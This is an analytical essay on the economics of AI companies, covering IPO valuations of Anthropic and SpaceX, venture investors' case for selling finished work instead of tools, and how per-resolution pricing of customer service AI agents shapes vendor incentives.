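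The estimate helps to justify a very high share price because it suggests a company has room to keep growing. Nolan reports that Anthropic might go public at a valuation of $2 trillion. Suppose investors want a return of 10 percent a year for four years and then value the company at 25 times its yearly profit. Anthropic would have to be worth about $2.9 trillion by then and earn about $117 billion a year in profit. If it kept a quarter of its revenue as profit, it would need revenue of about $470 billion a year.

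The $470 billion exceeds the $300 billion estimate for all business software that Rampell used in 2024, but it is only 1.6 percent of $30 trillion, a share that looks easily attainable. An investor who thinks AI companies can only sell software should therefore consider the price too high, while one who thinks they can sell labor might not. The profit margin and the multiple are assumptions, but changing them moderately would not make the software market look comfortably large enough.

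SpaceX needs a large AI market even more. It went public in June at a valuation close to $1.8 trillion, in the largest IPO in history (Sathiaseelan, 2026, *The $1.8 Trillion Question*). That was about 96 times its annual revenue of $18.7 billion. By the same calculation, SpaceX would need about $420 billion of revenue in four years, and winning the entire market that Morningstar estimates for Starlink would provide less than a third of it. Most of the rest would probably have to come from its AI business, which had an operating loss of $6.4 billion on revenue of $3.2 billion in 2025.

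Nolan compares the claims with those of the dot-com boom. In October 1999, the 199 internet stocks that the Morgan Stanley analyst Mary Meeker followed were worth $450 billion, or about 21 times their sales. A $2 trillion valuation would be about 31 times Anthropic's annualized revenue in July, so by this measure both AI offerings are more expensive than those stocks were. But Anthropic's annualized revenue had grown more than sevenfold in seven months, and if it kept growing at near that rate, 31 times sales could turn out to be cheap.

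### Critics and the Uber precedent

Fred Hickey, who writes an investment newsletter, called Anthropic's reported figure nonsense and pointed out that the whole US economy produces $32.5 trillion a year. Axios' *SpaceX's galaxy math* (2026) makes a similar comparison for SpaceX. The comparison conveys the size of the numbers but doesn't show that they are impossible, because both companies can sell abroad. World output is a fairer comparison, and $30 trillion is a quarter of it. That is still implausible as revenue for one company or even one industry, especially if customers keep any of the savings.

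Brunicki told Nolan that professional investors don't rely on the number. He said they build their own models of a company's future cash flows from its contracts, current markets and planned products, usually looking about five years ahead, and treat the market estimate as a kind of mission statement. He is probably right about the next five years. But much of a fast-growing company's value depends on cash flows after that, when contracts are of little help and investors have to assume how long growth will last. A belief that AI can take over a large part of the world's paid work could easily influence that assumption.

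Brunicki thinks small investors are more likely to take the figure at face value. SpaceX's *EU Prospectus Summary* (2026) describes a part of the offering meant for European retail investors. The company does warn in its US filing that its market estimates may be inaccurate and that investors should not give them undue weight.

Uber made a similar claim before its 2019 IPO. According to Nolan, the company calculated a $6 trillion market by valuing all the miles people travel worldwide in personal cars and on public transport. Some analysts dismissed this as aggressive marketing. Most of those miles were never for sale, because people who drive themselves to work don't pay a driver. Estimates based on all the work AI could do have the same weakness wherever people would rather keep doing the work themselves.

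Uber reported revenue of about $44 billion for 2024, or 0.7 percent of the $6 trillion market estimate. An investor who took the estimate literally would have expected far too much. But Uber still became a large and profitable company, so the estimate was not proof of a bad business.

### Who controls the two companies

If investors like the idea of selling labor, they might push SpaceX and Anthropic toward autonomous products. But neither company will give its new shareholders much say.

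Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company that must balance its stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct materially affects. Its stated purpose is to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. Workers who lose their jobs to its products could count among the people affected. But they could not sue to enforce the balancing duty, because Delaware law lets only stockholders do so.

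Two other bodies control most of the votes. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders will hold one special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general stockholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. The founders' company could therefore outvote all public shareholders combined on these matters. Anthropic says that neither the trust's shares nor the founders' special share carries any right to profits.

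Musk controls SpaceX through a class of shares with 10 votes each, whose holders elect a majority of the board. According to capefearadvisors, he holds about 85 percent of all votes, so he can ignore other shareholders. But unlike the Anthropic founders' special share, his shares rise and fall in value with the company, and he loses more money than other shareholders do when the price falls.

These arrangements would let either company turn down profitable work, but also build more autonomous systems than shareholders want. Founder control lets founders act on their own preferences, and people who start AI companies are often keener on capable, independent AI than investors such as pension funds are. The trust is a more serious constraint on Anthropic because its trustees neither run the company nor profit from it. However, trustees and directors rarely decide whether an agent should ask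 for approval before issuing a refund. Product teams make most of those choices, and they can respond to sales targets even without pressure from shareholders.

### The need for more capital

Investors can influence a company without votes if it keeps needing their money. In the first quarter of 2026, SpaceX's capital spending was $10.1 billion, more than twice its revenue, and $7.7 billion of that went to AI. Its adjusted earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization were $1.1 billion, about $9 billion less than its capital spending. capefearadvisors expected the IPO to raise $50 billion to $75 billion, enough to cover that quarterly gap for about one and a half to two years.

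The newsletter also estimates that SpaceX would need $850 billion to $900 billion of capital through 2030 to win modest shares of the markets it claims, even leaving out enterprise applications. The newsletter identifies sources for only $200 billion to $275 billion of that. The estimate depends heavily on which market shares SpaceX aims for. Musk could aim lower, but SpaceX would then find it harder to deliver the growth that investors paid for in June.

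A high share price also makes acquisitions cheaper. SpaceX has an option to buy Cursor, the maker of an AI coding tool, for $60 billion of its own shares, valued at their market price shortly before the deal closes. If the share price halved, SpaceX would have to hand over twice as many shares. Backing out could cost it $10 billion in fees. Musk therefore has reason to care what investors think of SpaceX's AI business, even though they can't outvote him.

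Anthropic's need for capital is harder to measure because its October filing left blank the share price, the number of shares and the amount it would raise. Some existing stockholders also planned to sell shares in the offering, and Anthropic would receive nothing from those sales.

Under a May 2026 agreement, Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month to rent computing through May 2029, with lower payments in the first two months, according to capefearadvisors. The full rate comes to $15 billion a year, nearly a quarter of Anthropic's annualized revenue in July and almost five times what SpaceX's AI business earned in 2025. If investors became less willing to fund Anthropic, SpaceX could lose its best evidence that AI companies will pay for its data centers. Both companies therefore depend on investors continuing to believe in a very large market for AI, regardless of who holds voting control.

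## Sequoia's case for selling finished work instead of tools

Venture capital firms use much the same reasoning as SpaceX and Anthropic, but they invest earlier and often advise founders on what to build. Julien Bek, a partner at Sequoia, wrote the firm's essay *Services* in March 2026 to persuade founders to build autopilots, which deliver finished work, instead of copilots. He predicted that the next trillion-dollar company would be a software company that looks like a services firm.

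### Bek's argument

Bek begins with a common worry among founders, that the next version of Anthropic's model Claude will do everything their product does. He argues that a startup selling a tool has to stay ahead of the model, while one selling the work gains from each new model because its service becomes faster and cheaper to provide.

Bek separates intelligence from judgment to decide which work AI can take over. Intelligence means following rules, however complicated, as a programmer does when turning a specification into code or looking for a bug. Judgment draws on experience and taste, as in deciding which feature to build next. Bek thinks AI can already do most of the intelligence work in some fields without help. Programming was the first of these fields because so much of it is intelligence work, and he says programming accounts for over half of all use of AI tools across professions.

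A copilot leaves judgment and responsibility for the result with the professional who buys it. According to Bek, Harvey, which makes AI for lawyers, sells mainly to law firms. Crosby sells to companies that need nondisclosure agreements, so they no longer pay a law firm to draft them. Bek prefers Crosby's position because companies spend six dollars on services for every dollar on software.

Bek advises founders to start with work that companies already outsource. These companies accept that outsiders can do the work, have a budget for it, and are used to paying for a result. Changing suppliers is also much easier than reorganizing a department. The startup can later move toward work that companies do in-house, which Bek considers the long-term market. That work often needs more judgment, but he expects AI systems to learn it as they collect data on what good decisions look like in each field.

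Cognition (2026), which makes the coding agent Devin, reports that Citi cut its spending on technology vendors by 30 percent after giving Devin to 14,000 engineers. This fits the first part of Bek's plan, since the saving came from outside suppliers. But Citi's own engineers use Devin, so the same product can assist a company's staff while replacing its contractors.

Bek lists ten promising fields, with combined markets of about $1.1 trillion to $1.4 trillion a year. The largest is management consulting, at $300 billion to $400 billion, which he concedes is mostly judgment. Some of the others are short of workers. The United States has lost roughly 340,000 accountants in five years while demand has grown, and many insurance claims adjusters are nearing retirement. Employers in these fields may want autopilots because they can't find staff.

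Bek's claim about new models is only partly convincing. A better model also lowers costs for every competitor, and it may let customers do the work themselves with a general-purpose assistant. To keep the gain, a startup needs something its rivals lack, such as data from its customers. Sellers of tools, such as Harvey, can benefit from better models too. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Harvey closes a $550M round at a $15.6bn valuation* that Harvey sends each task to the cheapest model that can handle it well. Its costs therefore fall as models get cheaper.

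### Earlier versions and their market figures

Other investors made similar arguments before Bek. Foundation Capital's *AI leads a service as software paradigm shift* describes responsibility for the result moving from the buyer to the seller. A company that buys accounting software still has to prepare its own tax return, but one that buys a tax service can hold the seller responsible for the return. Foundation Capital puts the opportunity at $4.6 trillion. Half of that is worldwide salaries in sales and marketing, software engineering, security and human resources, and the other half is outsourced services.

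The total probably counts some pay twice, because outsourcing firms employ many of the world's programmers and pay them out of their fees. It also relies on growth that had not yet happened. The $2.3 trillion for outsourcing matches a forecast for IT services spending in 2028, up from $1.5 trillion in 2024.

Rampell of Andreessen Horowitz described AI as a way to turn capital into labor, since a company can spend money on engineers and chips to get code that does a job. His colleagues George and Rodriguez (2025), in *AI Will Supercharge Modelbusters*, put the market for white-collar services at $6 trillion, or 20 times what the United States spends on business software. Rampell did not expect white-collar work to end. In some of his examples, AI could earn money without taking anyone's job by meeting sudden demand that employers can't meet by hiring, such as when an airline needs thousands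 of trained support staff after a computer failure.

Swisher, writing for the investment firm Coatue in *AI Is Hitting a New Inflection Point*, expects a $0.2 trillion software market to give way to a $5.5 trillion market for "services-as-software", but he doesn't specify which services he counts. Mechanize, a startup founded in 2025, went furthest by setting out to automate all work and treating the world's wages, about $60 trillion a year, as its potential market.

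These firms disagree about how much larger the new market is. Coatue puts it at 25 times the size of the software market, Andreessen Horowitz at 20 times, and Bek at six times. All three base their estimates on what companies now pay for the work, not on what an AI vendor could charge.

### How competition lowers the price

Bek gives the example of a company that spends $10,000 a year on QuickBooks, an accounting program, and $120,000 on an accountant to close the books. An autopilot that did the accountant's job would compete for a budget 12 times as large as the software's, but the company would have little reason to switch if the autopilot also cost $120,000. If it were priced at 30 percent of the accountant's wage, its seller would earn $36,000 a year, still 3.6 times what the company pays for QuickBooks.

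Actual prices seem to be lower. F-Prime Capital's *How much labor spend will AI capture?* reports that AI vendors charge 10 to 20 percent of the cost of the labor they replace. At that rate, the autopilot would cost the company $12,000 to $24,000. If the company no longer needed QuickBooks, its spending on software and AI would rise by only $2,000 to $14,000.

The result is worse for investors under Bek's general ratio. If AI took over all of the services and vendors charged 10 to 20 percent of the old price, every six dollars now spent on services would bring in between 60 cents and $1.20. The market for autopilots would be about as large as the existing software market.

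Competition can push prices this low because rival vendors have access to similar models. A vendor with no rivals could charge a little less than the accountant. But once several vendors can do the job, each can win customers by undercutting the others, until the price approaches the cost of running the service, which depends little on an accountant's salary.

In F-Prime's customer support example, about 40 percent of a typical budget goes to fixed costs such as management, and the other 60 percent goes to the people who answer customers. If AI handled three quarters of those people's work, which F-Prime considers optimistic, and vendors charged 10 to 20 percent of what that work costs now, vendors would collect 4.5 to 9 percent of the budget. F-Prime's headline estimate, that AI can reach 10 to 20 percent of labor spending, is more optimistic than this example. F-Prime still expects spending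 on software to grow two- to threefold.

Other estimates vary widely. George and Rodriguez report that companies cut their costs by about 60 percent when they move service spending to Decagon, which sells customer service agents. Decagon could therefore be earning up to 40 percent of the old cost, though the remainder may include other expenses. They also suggest that vendors might charge 10 percent of what they save a customer, a fee of about $11,000 in the accounting example. Cognition puts Citi's return at more than 20 times its investment. If that means Citi saved more than $20 for each dollar it paid Cognition, Cognition received less than 5 percent of the savings.

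In *Sequoia's "Services"*, from his financial technology newsletter, Beliūnas (2026) gives an even lower figure of three cents spent on AI for every dollar companies stop spending on people. He concludes that labor budgets "evaporate" instead of moving to AI vendors. Three percent of the accountant's pay is $3,600, much less than QuickBooks costs. But companies cut staff for many reasons, and a firm that closes a failing division may not buy any AI to replace those workers. The ratio is therefore weak evidence of what an autopilot can charge.

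Lower prices can also attract new customers. A vendor that charges $12,000 instead of $36,000 needs three times as many customers to earn the same revenue. It might find them among small businesses that couldn't afford an accountant. Existing customers are less likely to make up the difference, because a company that closes its books monthly won't close them more often when the price falls.

Low prices also limit how much human review a vendor can afford. A vendor charging $36,000 a year could pay a $120,000 accountant to spend about 12 hours a week on each customer before losing money, even if the AI cost nothing to run. At $12,000, it could pay for only about four hours. A vendor in a crowded market may therefore have to remove human reviewers whether or not its investors care about autonomy.

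### Whether investors pay more for autonomy

If investors valued autonomy for its own sake, they might pay more per dollar of revenue for an autopilot than for a copilot. The table compares valuations with annualized revenue for four companies. The figures come from Sierra's *Series F (Building the digital front door)* (2026), Stanciuc's report on Harvey, Nordqvist's *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value* (2026), and two announcements by Cognition, including *Do it all with Devin* (2026). Harvey's March revenue is estimated from Stanciuc's report that it roughly doubled by September.

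| Company | Began as | Date in 2026 | Valuation | Annualized revenue | Valuation divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra | Autopilot | November | $30 billion | Over $400 million | 75 |
| Cognition | Autopilot | May | $26 billion | $492 million | 53 |
| Cognition | Autopilot | September | $48 billion | Almost $900 million | 53 |
| Cognition | Autopilot | December | $78 billion | Over $1.4 billion | 56 |
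| Harvey | Copilot | March | $11 billion | About $200 million | 55 |
| Harvey | Copilot | September | $15.6 billion | Over $400 million | 39 |
| Cursor | Copilot | August | $60 billion | $2.6 billion, from businesses | 23 |

The comparison leaves out Decagon and Crosby because it requires a valuation and a revenue figure from about the same time. A sale would have put a price on Decagon, but ServiceNow denied reports that it was interested in buying the company, according to PYMNTS's *ServiceNow Denies Reports of Takeover Interest in AI Agent Startup Decagon* (2026).

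Investors paid more for Cognition than for Harvey, relative to revenue, but this doesn't show that they pay more for autopilots. They also pay more for fast growth, and Cognition's faster growth can explain the whole difference. Its revenue rose by 83 percent in the 15 weeks before its September round, a pace that would multiply revenue by about 2.8 in six months. Harvey's roughly doubled in six months. If each company kept growing at its own pace for another six months, the September investors would have paid about 19 times the resulting revenue for Cognition and 20 times for Harvey.

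Harvey's history also counts against a premium for autonomy. In March, it was valued at about 55 times revenue, a slightly higher multiple than Cognition's in May. By September, Harvey's multiple had fallen to 39, even though Bek had described the company as moving quickly toward becoming an autopilot.

Cursor's low multiple is harder to interpret. SpaceX went ahead with its all-share purchase of the company partly for data that could improve its AI models. ServerNews' *SpaceXAI купила Cursor за $60 млрд* (2026) reports that the two companies agreed on the price in April. The revenue figure dates from June, so if revenue grew in between, SpaceX agreed to pay more than 23 times revenue. But the revenue figure leaves out individual subscribers, and including them would lower the multiple.

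Sierra is the best candidate for a premium. Its investors paid the same 20 times revenue six months ahead only if its revenue nearly quadruples in that time. Sierra builds customer service agents and charges for outcomes, so its investors may well be paying for autonomy. But investors may have been unusually willing to pay for any AI company at the time, because Sierra announced its round about a week after a five-year-old AI lab, evidently Anthropic, completed what Sierra's founders call the biggest IPO in history.

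Some of the companies are also hard to classify as autonomous or non-autonomous. Cognition's agents can work alone for long periods, but its customers are engineering teams that decide what to delegate. Crosby sells finished legal work, but its own lawyers do that work with help from AI, according to The Information's *Legal AI Startup Bids for Assets of Fallen Law Firm Weil Gotshal*. So even if investors pay a premium for companies that sell finished work, they aren't necessarily paying it for autonomous AI.

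High valuations create pressure for autonomy even without a premium. Under the same assumptions about returns and profit as in the Anthropic example, Sierra would need about $7 billion in annual revenue in four years, 17 times its current revenue. F-Prime reports that vendors such as Sierra often charge about $1 for a support interaction that costs $5 to $10 when a person handles it. At $1 each, Sierra would have to handle seven billion interactions a year, and it could afford to involve people in very few of them.

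### Why customers bought copilots first

Bek concedes that the fastest-growing AI companies of 2025 were copilots. This is awkward for his thesis, because customers could have bought autopilots if they had preferred them and the products had worked. George and Rodriguez's example of rapid growth was Cursor, which they said had gone from $2 million to $300 million in revenue.

Bek's explanation is that the models were not yet good enough. Changes in how people use Cursor give this some support. He says that by March 2026 agents started more tasks in Cursor than people did, while a year earlier most users had treated AI as autocomplete. Programmers were handing over more work inside a product they already used, which suggests that better models and user demand both contributed to the change. But Cursor decides which features its users see first, so the figure doesn't measure only what they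 want.

Bek expects many copilot companies to try to become autopilots, but he warns that they risk taking work away from their own customers. If Harvey sold finished contracts to businesses, it would compete with the law firms that pay for its software. Bek sees this conflict as an opening for new startups. So far, though, it hasn't stopped Harvey from growing from 1,300 customers in March to more than 3,000 in September. Some are legal departments at companies such as Microsoft, which could use Harvey to send less work to law firms without buying an autopilot.

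### Investors' stakes, liability and judgment

The firms that promote this thesis own shares in companies that benefit from it. Sequoia has led a funding round in Sierra, and *Serval Series C* (Dina, 2026) reports that Sequoia led a $150 million round in Serval in October 2026. Bek's essay had named Serval as a company automating IT support. Andreessen Horowitz co-led Cognition's September round. If later investors come to believe in a multitrillion-dollar market, they will pay more for these shares.

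That is a reason to distrust the market figures, but it doesn't establish a bias toward autopilots. *Harvey Raises Another $550M At A $15.5B Valuation* (Ambrogi, 2026) lists Sequoia, Andreessen Horowitz and Coatue among Harvey's investors, so all three also profit when a company that began as a copilot does well. They have also invested their clients' money based on the thesis, which makes it more than advertising. Even the companies they cite as examples don't always sell labor. Serval's co-founder Jake Stauch describes it as a replacement for platforms like ServiceNow, which suggests that some of its revenue will come from software budgets.

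Services also tend to be less profitable than software. Another customer costs a software company very little, while a service may need people to handle exceptions. Suppose QuickBooks charges $10,000 a year and keeps 80 cents of each dollar after direct costs, while an autopilot with accountants on its staff charges $12,000 and keeps 50 cents. The autopilot would make $6,000 from the labor market, less than the $8,000 QuickBooks makes from software.

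A vendor that sells a service may also have to pay for its mistakes. If one customer in 100 lost $200,000 each year and the vendor had to cover it, the average cost would be $2,000 per customer, or a sixth of the revenue if each customer paid $12,000 a year. This gives vendors a reason to keep people involved, especially in law or tax. But a vendor that charges a fixed price keeps whatever it saves by using fewer people, while a law firm that bills by the hour has much less reason to want its lawyers to finish sooner.

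It is also uncertain how much judgment AI can learn from the data Bek has in mind. A startup that begins with routine contracts will mostly collect data on routine contracts. Feedback on harder decisions arrives slowly. A company may not know for years whether it was right to postpone a software upgrade, and even then other events could explain the outcome. Customers may sometimes want a person's judgment because they want someone to be answerable for it, and a more capable model would not change that.

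Cognition's newest products are moving in the direction Bek predicted. Its Devin Bots handle a whole area of a customer's software, for example by turning every bug report into a fix. An earlier feature lets Devin start work when something happens in another program, without anyone opening a chat. These systems need less direction than a tool that waits for instructions, but people still choose the goals, the part of programming that Bek classified as judgment.

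### Whether investors moved before customers

Investors were recommending products that replace labor at least a year before those products became the main source of growth. Rampell published his essay in August 2024, and Foundation Capital was still describing Cursor as essentially autocomplete when it promoted service as software. By Bek's account, copilots were still growing fastest in 2025. This timing is equally consistent with investors pressuring companies to build such products and with investors correctly predicting the market.

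The large rounds of 2026 look more like a response to sales. Cognition's valuation tripled between May and December, while its revenue grew almost as fast. Dina (2026) points out in *Cognition hit $48bn without paying a higher multiple* that investors in a bubble usually pay more and more for each dollar of revenue, which did not happen between May and September. But at 53 times revenue, the price was still very high, and investors were paying almost entirely for sales that Cognition had yet to make.

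Revenue also depends partly on investment, since the money Cognition raises helps it win customers. Nvidia both invested in Cognition and uses Devin to design chips, so it is harder for outsiders to judge how much demand would exist without the investment. Large customers such as Citi are better evidence of demand, since they have no obvious reason to buy a product that doesn't help them.

Investors probably have more influence on startups that have no customers yet. Beliūnas writes that the ten largest venture firms account for 43 percent of the capital raised, and that their published theses on AI are almost interchangeable. If those firms all prefer autopilots, a founder with a good idea for a copilot may struggle to raise money before any customer can try it. The valuations of successful companies can't show how often that happens.

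## Customer service paid for by the solved case

Customer service was one of the first kinds of office work for which companies paid AI vendors by result. But customers often leave without saying whether they got what they needed, so whether the company pays for those cases depends on how the vendor defines a solved case.

### Prices and definitions

Fin is an AI agent from the company formerly called Intercom, now also called Fin. It costs $0.99 per resolution, according to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*. The company counts a resolution when the customer confirms that Fin's last answer helped, or leaves without asking for anything more. It charges at most once per conversation, and a reply to a greeting does not count as an answer. Companies that run Fin on another vendor's help desk pay $49 a month, which covers 50 resolutions. For them, a case counts as resolved after the customer has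 been silent for 24 hours.

On May 18, 2026, the help desk software company Zendesk introduced new definitions of a resolution. If a customer asks for nothing more within 72 hours, a language model reads the conversation and judges whether the agent met the request. Zendesk charges only for cases that pass, which it calls "verified" resolutions. It calls those that fail "contained" resolutions. The blogs of two other vendors, Macha and Coworker, put the price at $1.50 per resolution bought in advance and $2.00 otherwise, but they disagree about whether Zendesk publishes these rates.

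Salesforce's Agentforce line of AI agents includes one for customer service, called Help Agent. The company's *Agentforce Pricing* lists a Help Agent resolution at $2. In *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options*, Salesforce executive Prasad Raje told Martin what counts as a resolution. The conversation must have at least two turns, and the customer's final feedback must not be explicitly negative. The customer must also either finish without going to a person or leave explicitly positive feedback. Salesforce could therefore apparently charge for a case that a person finished, if the customer praised the agent.

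Sierra has no public price list. According to its *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents*, the company and the buyer agree in advance on the criteria for each outcome. Outside estimates of the price are about $1 per interaction (F-Prime Capital), about $1.50 per resolution (Sacra's *Decagon per-resolution outcome pricing*), and $1 to $2.50 (Pejchinoska), a range Sierra has never confirmed. These estimates can all be right, because Sierra negotiates each contract and some cases replace a 20-minute technical support call. The best available estimate is therefore $1 to $2.50.

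| Vendor | Price per solved case | If the customer stops replying | If a person takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fin | $0.99 | Charged, if Fin's last message was an answer | Free, unless the buyer had set up the handoff in advance |
| Zendesk | $1.50 to $2.00 (reported) | Charged after 72 hours, if a language model judges the case solved | Free |
| Salesforce Help Agent | $2.00 | Charged after two hours in a chat or 10 minutes on a call | Free, unless the customer's final feedback is positive |
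| Sierra | $1.00 to $2.50 (reported) | Depends on the contract | Free in most cases |

### Customers who stop replying

A customer who stops replying may have solved the problem, given up, or decided to phone instead. Intercom charges in all three cases, as long as the customer received an answer and didn't ask for more help. Sher confirms that this includes a customer who leaves because the answer was frustrating. If Fin detects the frustration and passes the case to a person, Intercom doesn't charge.

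Intercom can charge for a case even when the customer has asked for a person. Buyers can set Fin to collect information before a handoff. According to Sher, if the customer asks for a person but stops replying before giving that information, Intercom counts the case as resolved and charges for it. This is hard to defend, since the customer has explicitly said that the answer was not enough.

When Salesforce (2026) announced Help Agent in June, it promised no charge if a customer "walks away unhappy". Under Raje's definition, this promise applies only if the customer says they are unhappy. Raje told Martin that when someone closes a browser tab, Salesforce can't see why or what they do next.

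Zendesk's check is better for buyers because silence alone doesn't trigger a charge. Suppose 10,000 customers a month give up quietly after an unhelpful answer. Intercom would charge $9,900 at $0.99 each. If Zendesk's model wrongly passed a fifth of those conversations, Zendesk would charge $3,000 at its lower rate of $1.50 each. However, as TechRadar's *Stop thinking of agents as software* points out, the model belongs to Zendesk. It also reads only the text of the conversation, so if the agent promises a refund that never arrives, the conversation may still look like a success.

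The definitions are complicated enough that vendors' own staff can get them wrong. At a company event, Intercom said that it would not charge if a member of the buyer's staff replied after Fin. After a buyer complained, Intercom corrected this in a forum discussion, *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*. Only a request from the customer cancels the charge. The buyer objected that staff would have no reason to step into a chat unless Fin had left something unsolved.

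Siena, a competing vendor, quotes an operations manager who spent five hours a week arguing with a vendor about which cases counted as resolved. Siena has an interest in making per-case pricing look bad, but a buyer with many customers who go silent has good reason to check which cases are billed as resolved.

Intercom's pricing also gives it a financial incentive to have Fin answer rather than ask questions. Intercom charges $0.99 if the customer leaves after Fin gives an answer, but nothing if the customer leaves after a clarifying question. If a customer writes that a parcel is late, for example, Fin could ask for the order number or send a general explanation of delivery times. The question is more likely to help, but if the customer then leaves, Intercom earns money only if Fin sent the explanation. There is no evidence that Intercom has designed Fin to exploit this.

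### How the price rewards a higher resolution rate

Suppose a company receives 100,000 cases a month, and an AI agent priced at $0.99 per resolution solves half of them. If the vendor raises the resolution rate to 65 percent, the agent solves another 15,000 cases and the vendor earns another $14,850 a month.

A vendor that charges $100 a month for each human support agent's software has the opposite incentive. If the same improvement lets the company cut 15 of its 100 agents, this vendor loses $1,500 a month. People now handle 35,000 cases instead of 50,000. If each agent kept handling 500, the company would need only 70 agents, and the vendor would lose $3,000 a month. But the remaining cases are probably harder and take longer.

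Intercom moved away from relying on per-seat pricing for this reason. Stripe, the payments company that worked with Intercom on Fin's billing, gives the example of a buyer that might eventually need 200 customer service staff instead of 1,000. Charging by seat would cut Intercom's revenue from that buyer by 80 percent. Sierra advises buyers to ask older competitors how much their seat licenses will shrink. Investors had the same concern when the share prices of per-seat software companies fell in early 2026.

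A vendor that sells both seats and resolutions still comes out ahead. In the example, it gains $14,850 a month from resolutions and loses $1,500 from seats, for a net gain of $13,350. It therefore has a strong reason to replace the people who use its software.

The buyer usually wants the higher resolution rate too. At F-Prime's figure of $5 to $10 per interaction handled by a person, 15,000 more solved cases would save $75,000 to $150,000 a month, five to 10 times the extra fee. So the vendor's incentive to automate doesn't show that it is pushing for more automation than the buyer wants. The vendor and buyer disagree about cases the agent is unlikely to solve and cases it only appears to have solved.

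### When another attempt pays

An AI agent that has failed to solve a problem can try again or pass the customer to a person. If p is the chance that another attempt succeeds, P the price of a resolution and c the vendor's cost of making the attempt, the vendor gains on average when

pP > c

If a vendor charges $0.99 per solved case and each attempt costs it $0.05, another attempt is profitable on average when the chance of success is above about 5 percent. At a 20 percent chance, the vendor expects to earn about $0.20 and spend $0.05, a gain of about $0.15.

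A failed attempt can hurt the buyer more than the vendor. Suppose each failure costs the buyer $2 because it makes the customer angrier and the later conversation with a person longer. A success saves the buyer $7.50 of staff time, the middle of F-Prime's range, or $6.51 after the $0.99 fee. At a 20 percent chance of success, the expected gain is $1.30 and the expected loss is $1.60. Each attempt therefore leaves the buyer 30 cents worse off on average, while the vendor gains 15 cents.

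With these numbers, the buyer wants another attempt only when the chance of success is above about 24 percent. Between 5 and 24 percent, keeping the customer away from a person benefits the vendor and hurts the buyer. This gap depends on the cost of staff. Sacra puts human handling at $10 to $15, and at $12.50 the buyer would want another attempt whenever the chance of success is above 15 percent.

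Charging for silent customers makes the problem worse. Suppose another answer has no chance of solving the customer's problem, but 10 percent of customers give up quietly after reading it. The vendor then earns about 10 cents per attempt and spends five, so it profits from an answer that helps nobody.

The same pricing can also make a vendor give up too early. Suppose a billing dispute has a 30 percent chance of success but needs long reasoning and several checks, which cost the vendor $0.40. The vendor expects to earn only $0.30, so it would do better to hand the case over immediately, even though the buyer would gain about $0.55 on average from the attempt. Siena similarly argues that vendors paid only for full resolutions will neglect work that might need a person's help. A flat price can therefore lead to too many attempts on cheap cases and too few on expensive ones.

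Buyers can set their own rules for when Fin must pass a case to a person, so vendors don't control every handoff. Vendors also want buyers to renew. A buyer with 50,000 Fin resolutions a month pays $49,500, and the vendor would need more than 330,000 extra attempts at 15 cents each to replace one month of that revenue. The risk of losing a buyer discourages obvious abuse, but it has less effect on small design choices, because the buyer sees the resolution rate every month but may never learn how many customers gave up.

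### Contract terms that could correct this

One remedy is to cancel the fee when a customer comes back. Intercom does this if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help, even in a later billing period. If half of the people who gave up quietly came back this way, the vendor would lose half of what it earned from them. But the rule covers only the same conversation, so the fee may stand if the customer telephones instead.

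Another remedy is to make payment depend on satisfaction. Salesforce's rule about negative feedback and Zendesk's check both do this for single cases. A satisfaction floor would go further by reducing the whole month's fee if average satisfaction fell below an agreed level. That average could include surveys answered later, once customers knew whether the refund had arrived.

The most direct remedy is a penalty for failed attempts. In the example, an attempt benefits the vendor and buyer together only if its chance of success is above about 22 percent. A penalty of about 21 cents per failure would lead the vendor to use the same threshold. Charging the vendor the full $2 would be too much, because the vendor would then hand over every case with less than a 69 percent chance of success, including many that the agent should try.

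None of the four vendors' published terms includes a minimum level of customer satisfaction or a penalty for failure. Sierra negotiates the criteria with each buyer, so its private contracts could contain either. The common protection is that the buyer doesn't have to pay for a failure, but this doesn't compensate the buyer for an annoyed customer.

Someone would also have to check the results under any of these terms. Constellation Research's *Salesforce takes a run at outcome-based Help Agent pricing* expects haggling over definitions and asks who will audit the value. Intercom lets buyers find each conversation it charged for, and Salesforce will provide full transcripts in a dispute. Transcripts show whether the vendor followed its rules, but to find out whether customers got what they needed, a buyer would have to contact a sample of those who stopped replying.

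### Whether pricing has changed the products

Intercom's *From resolutions to outcomes* (2026) reports an average resolution rate of 67 percent for Fin in March, after increases every month. Salesforce (2026) reported an average of 76 percent when it completed its purchase of Intercom in September. If the two figures are comparable, the number of cases handled by people fell from 33 in every 100 to 24, a drop of more than a quarter in six months.

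But the figures don't show that pricing caused the rise. AI models were also improving, and Intercom had charged by resolution since 2023, so there is no recent period without this incentive for comparison. Salesforce offers a partial comparison because it earned no resolution fees on its own help site. By the time it announced pay-per-resolution pricing, Agentforce had handled 4.3 million inquiries there and resolved 70 percent of them. Saving on support was apparently enough of an incentive to reach a high rate.

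A change in definition can also raise the resolution rate. Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) explains that the company's automated resolution rate used to include only verified cases and now includes contained ones too. If 40 of every 100 conversations are verified and 20 are contained, the reported rate rises from 40 to 60 percent without the agent solving anything more. The buyer's bill stays the same, but a manager who wants to show progress can now report a higher rate.

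Vendors now allow their agents to do more. Help Agent can manage cases from the start, and buyers can add actions such as changing orders and scheduling appointments. Intercom says Fin reads and changes records in other systems when handling subscription changes and payment disputes. Sacra argues that buyers are more willing to give Decagon's agent difficult jobs, such as refunds and card replacements, because escalations are free and buyers pay the higher rate only if the agent finishes the job.

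Pricing by resolution may well have contributed to this. But Salesforce was already selling actions at $0.10 each in 2025, before it charged for resolutions, so it had another financial reason to build actions. Buyers also limit what agents may do. F-Prime finds that companies are unwilling to connect agents to high-risk systems such as payments and prescription orders.

In the clearest documented case linking pricing and handoffs, Intercom changed its pricing to accommodate human involvement instead of removing it. Some customers wanted Fin to gather information and start work on a difficult case, then pass it to a person for confirmation, because their policies required human oversight. Intercom earned nothing from this under its original pricing. In March 2026, it began charging $0.99 for handoffs that the buyer had set up in advance.

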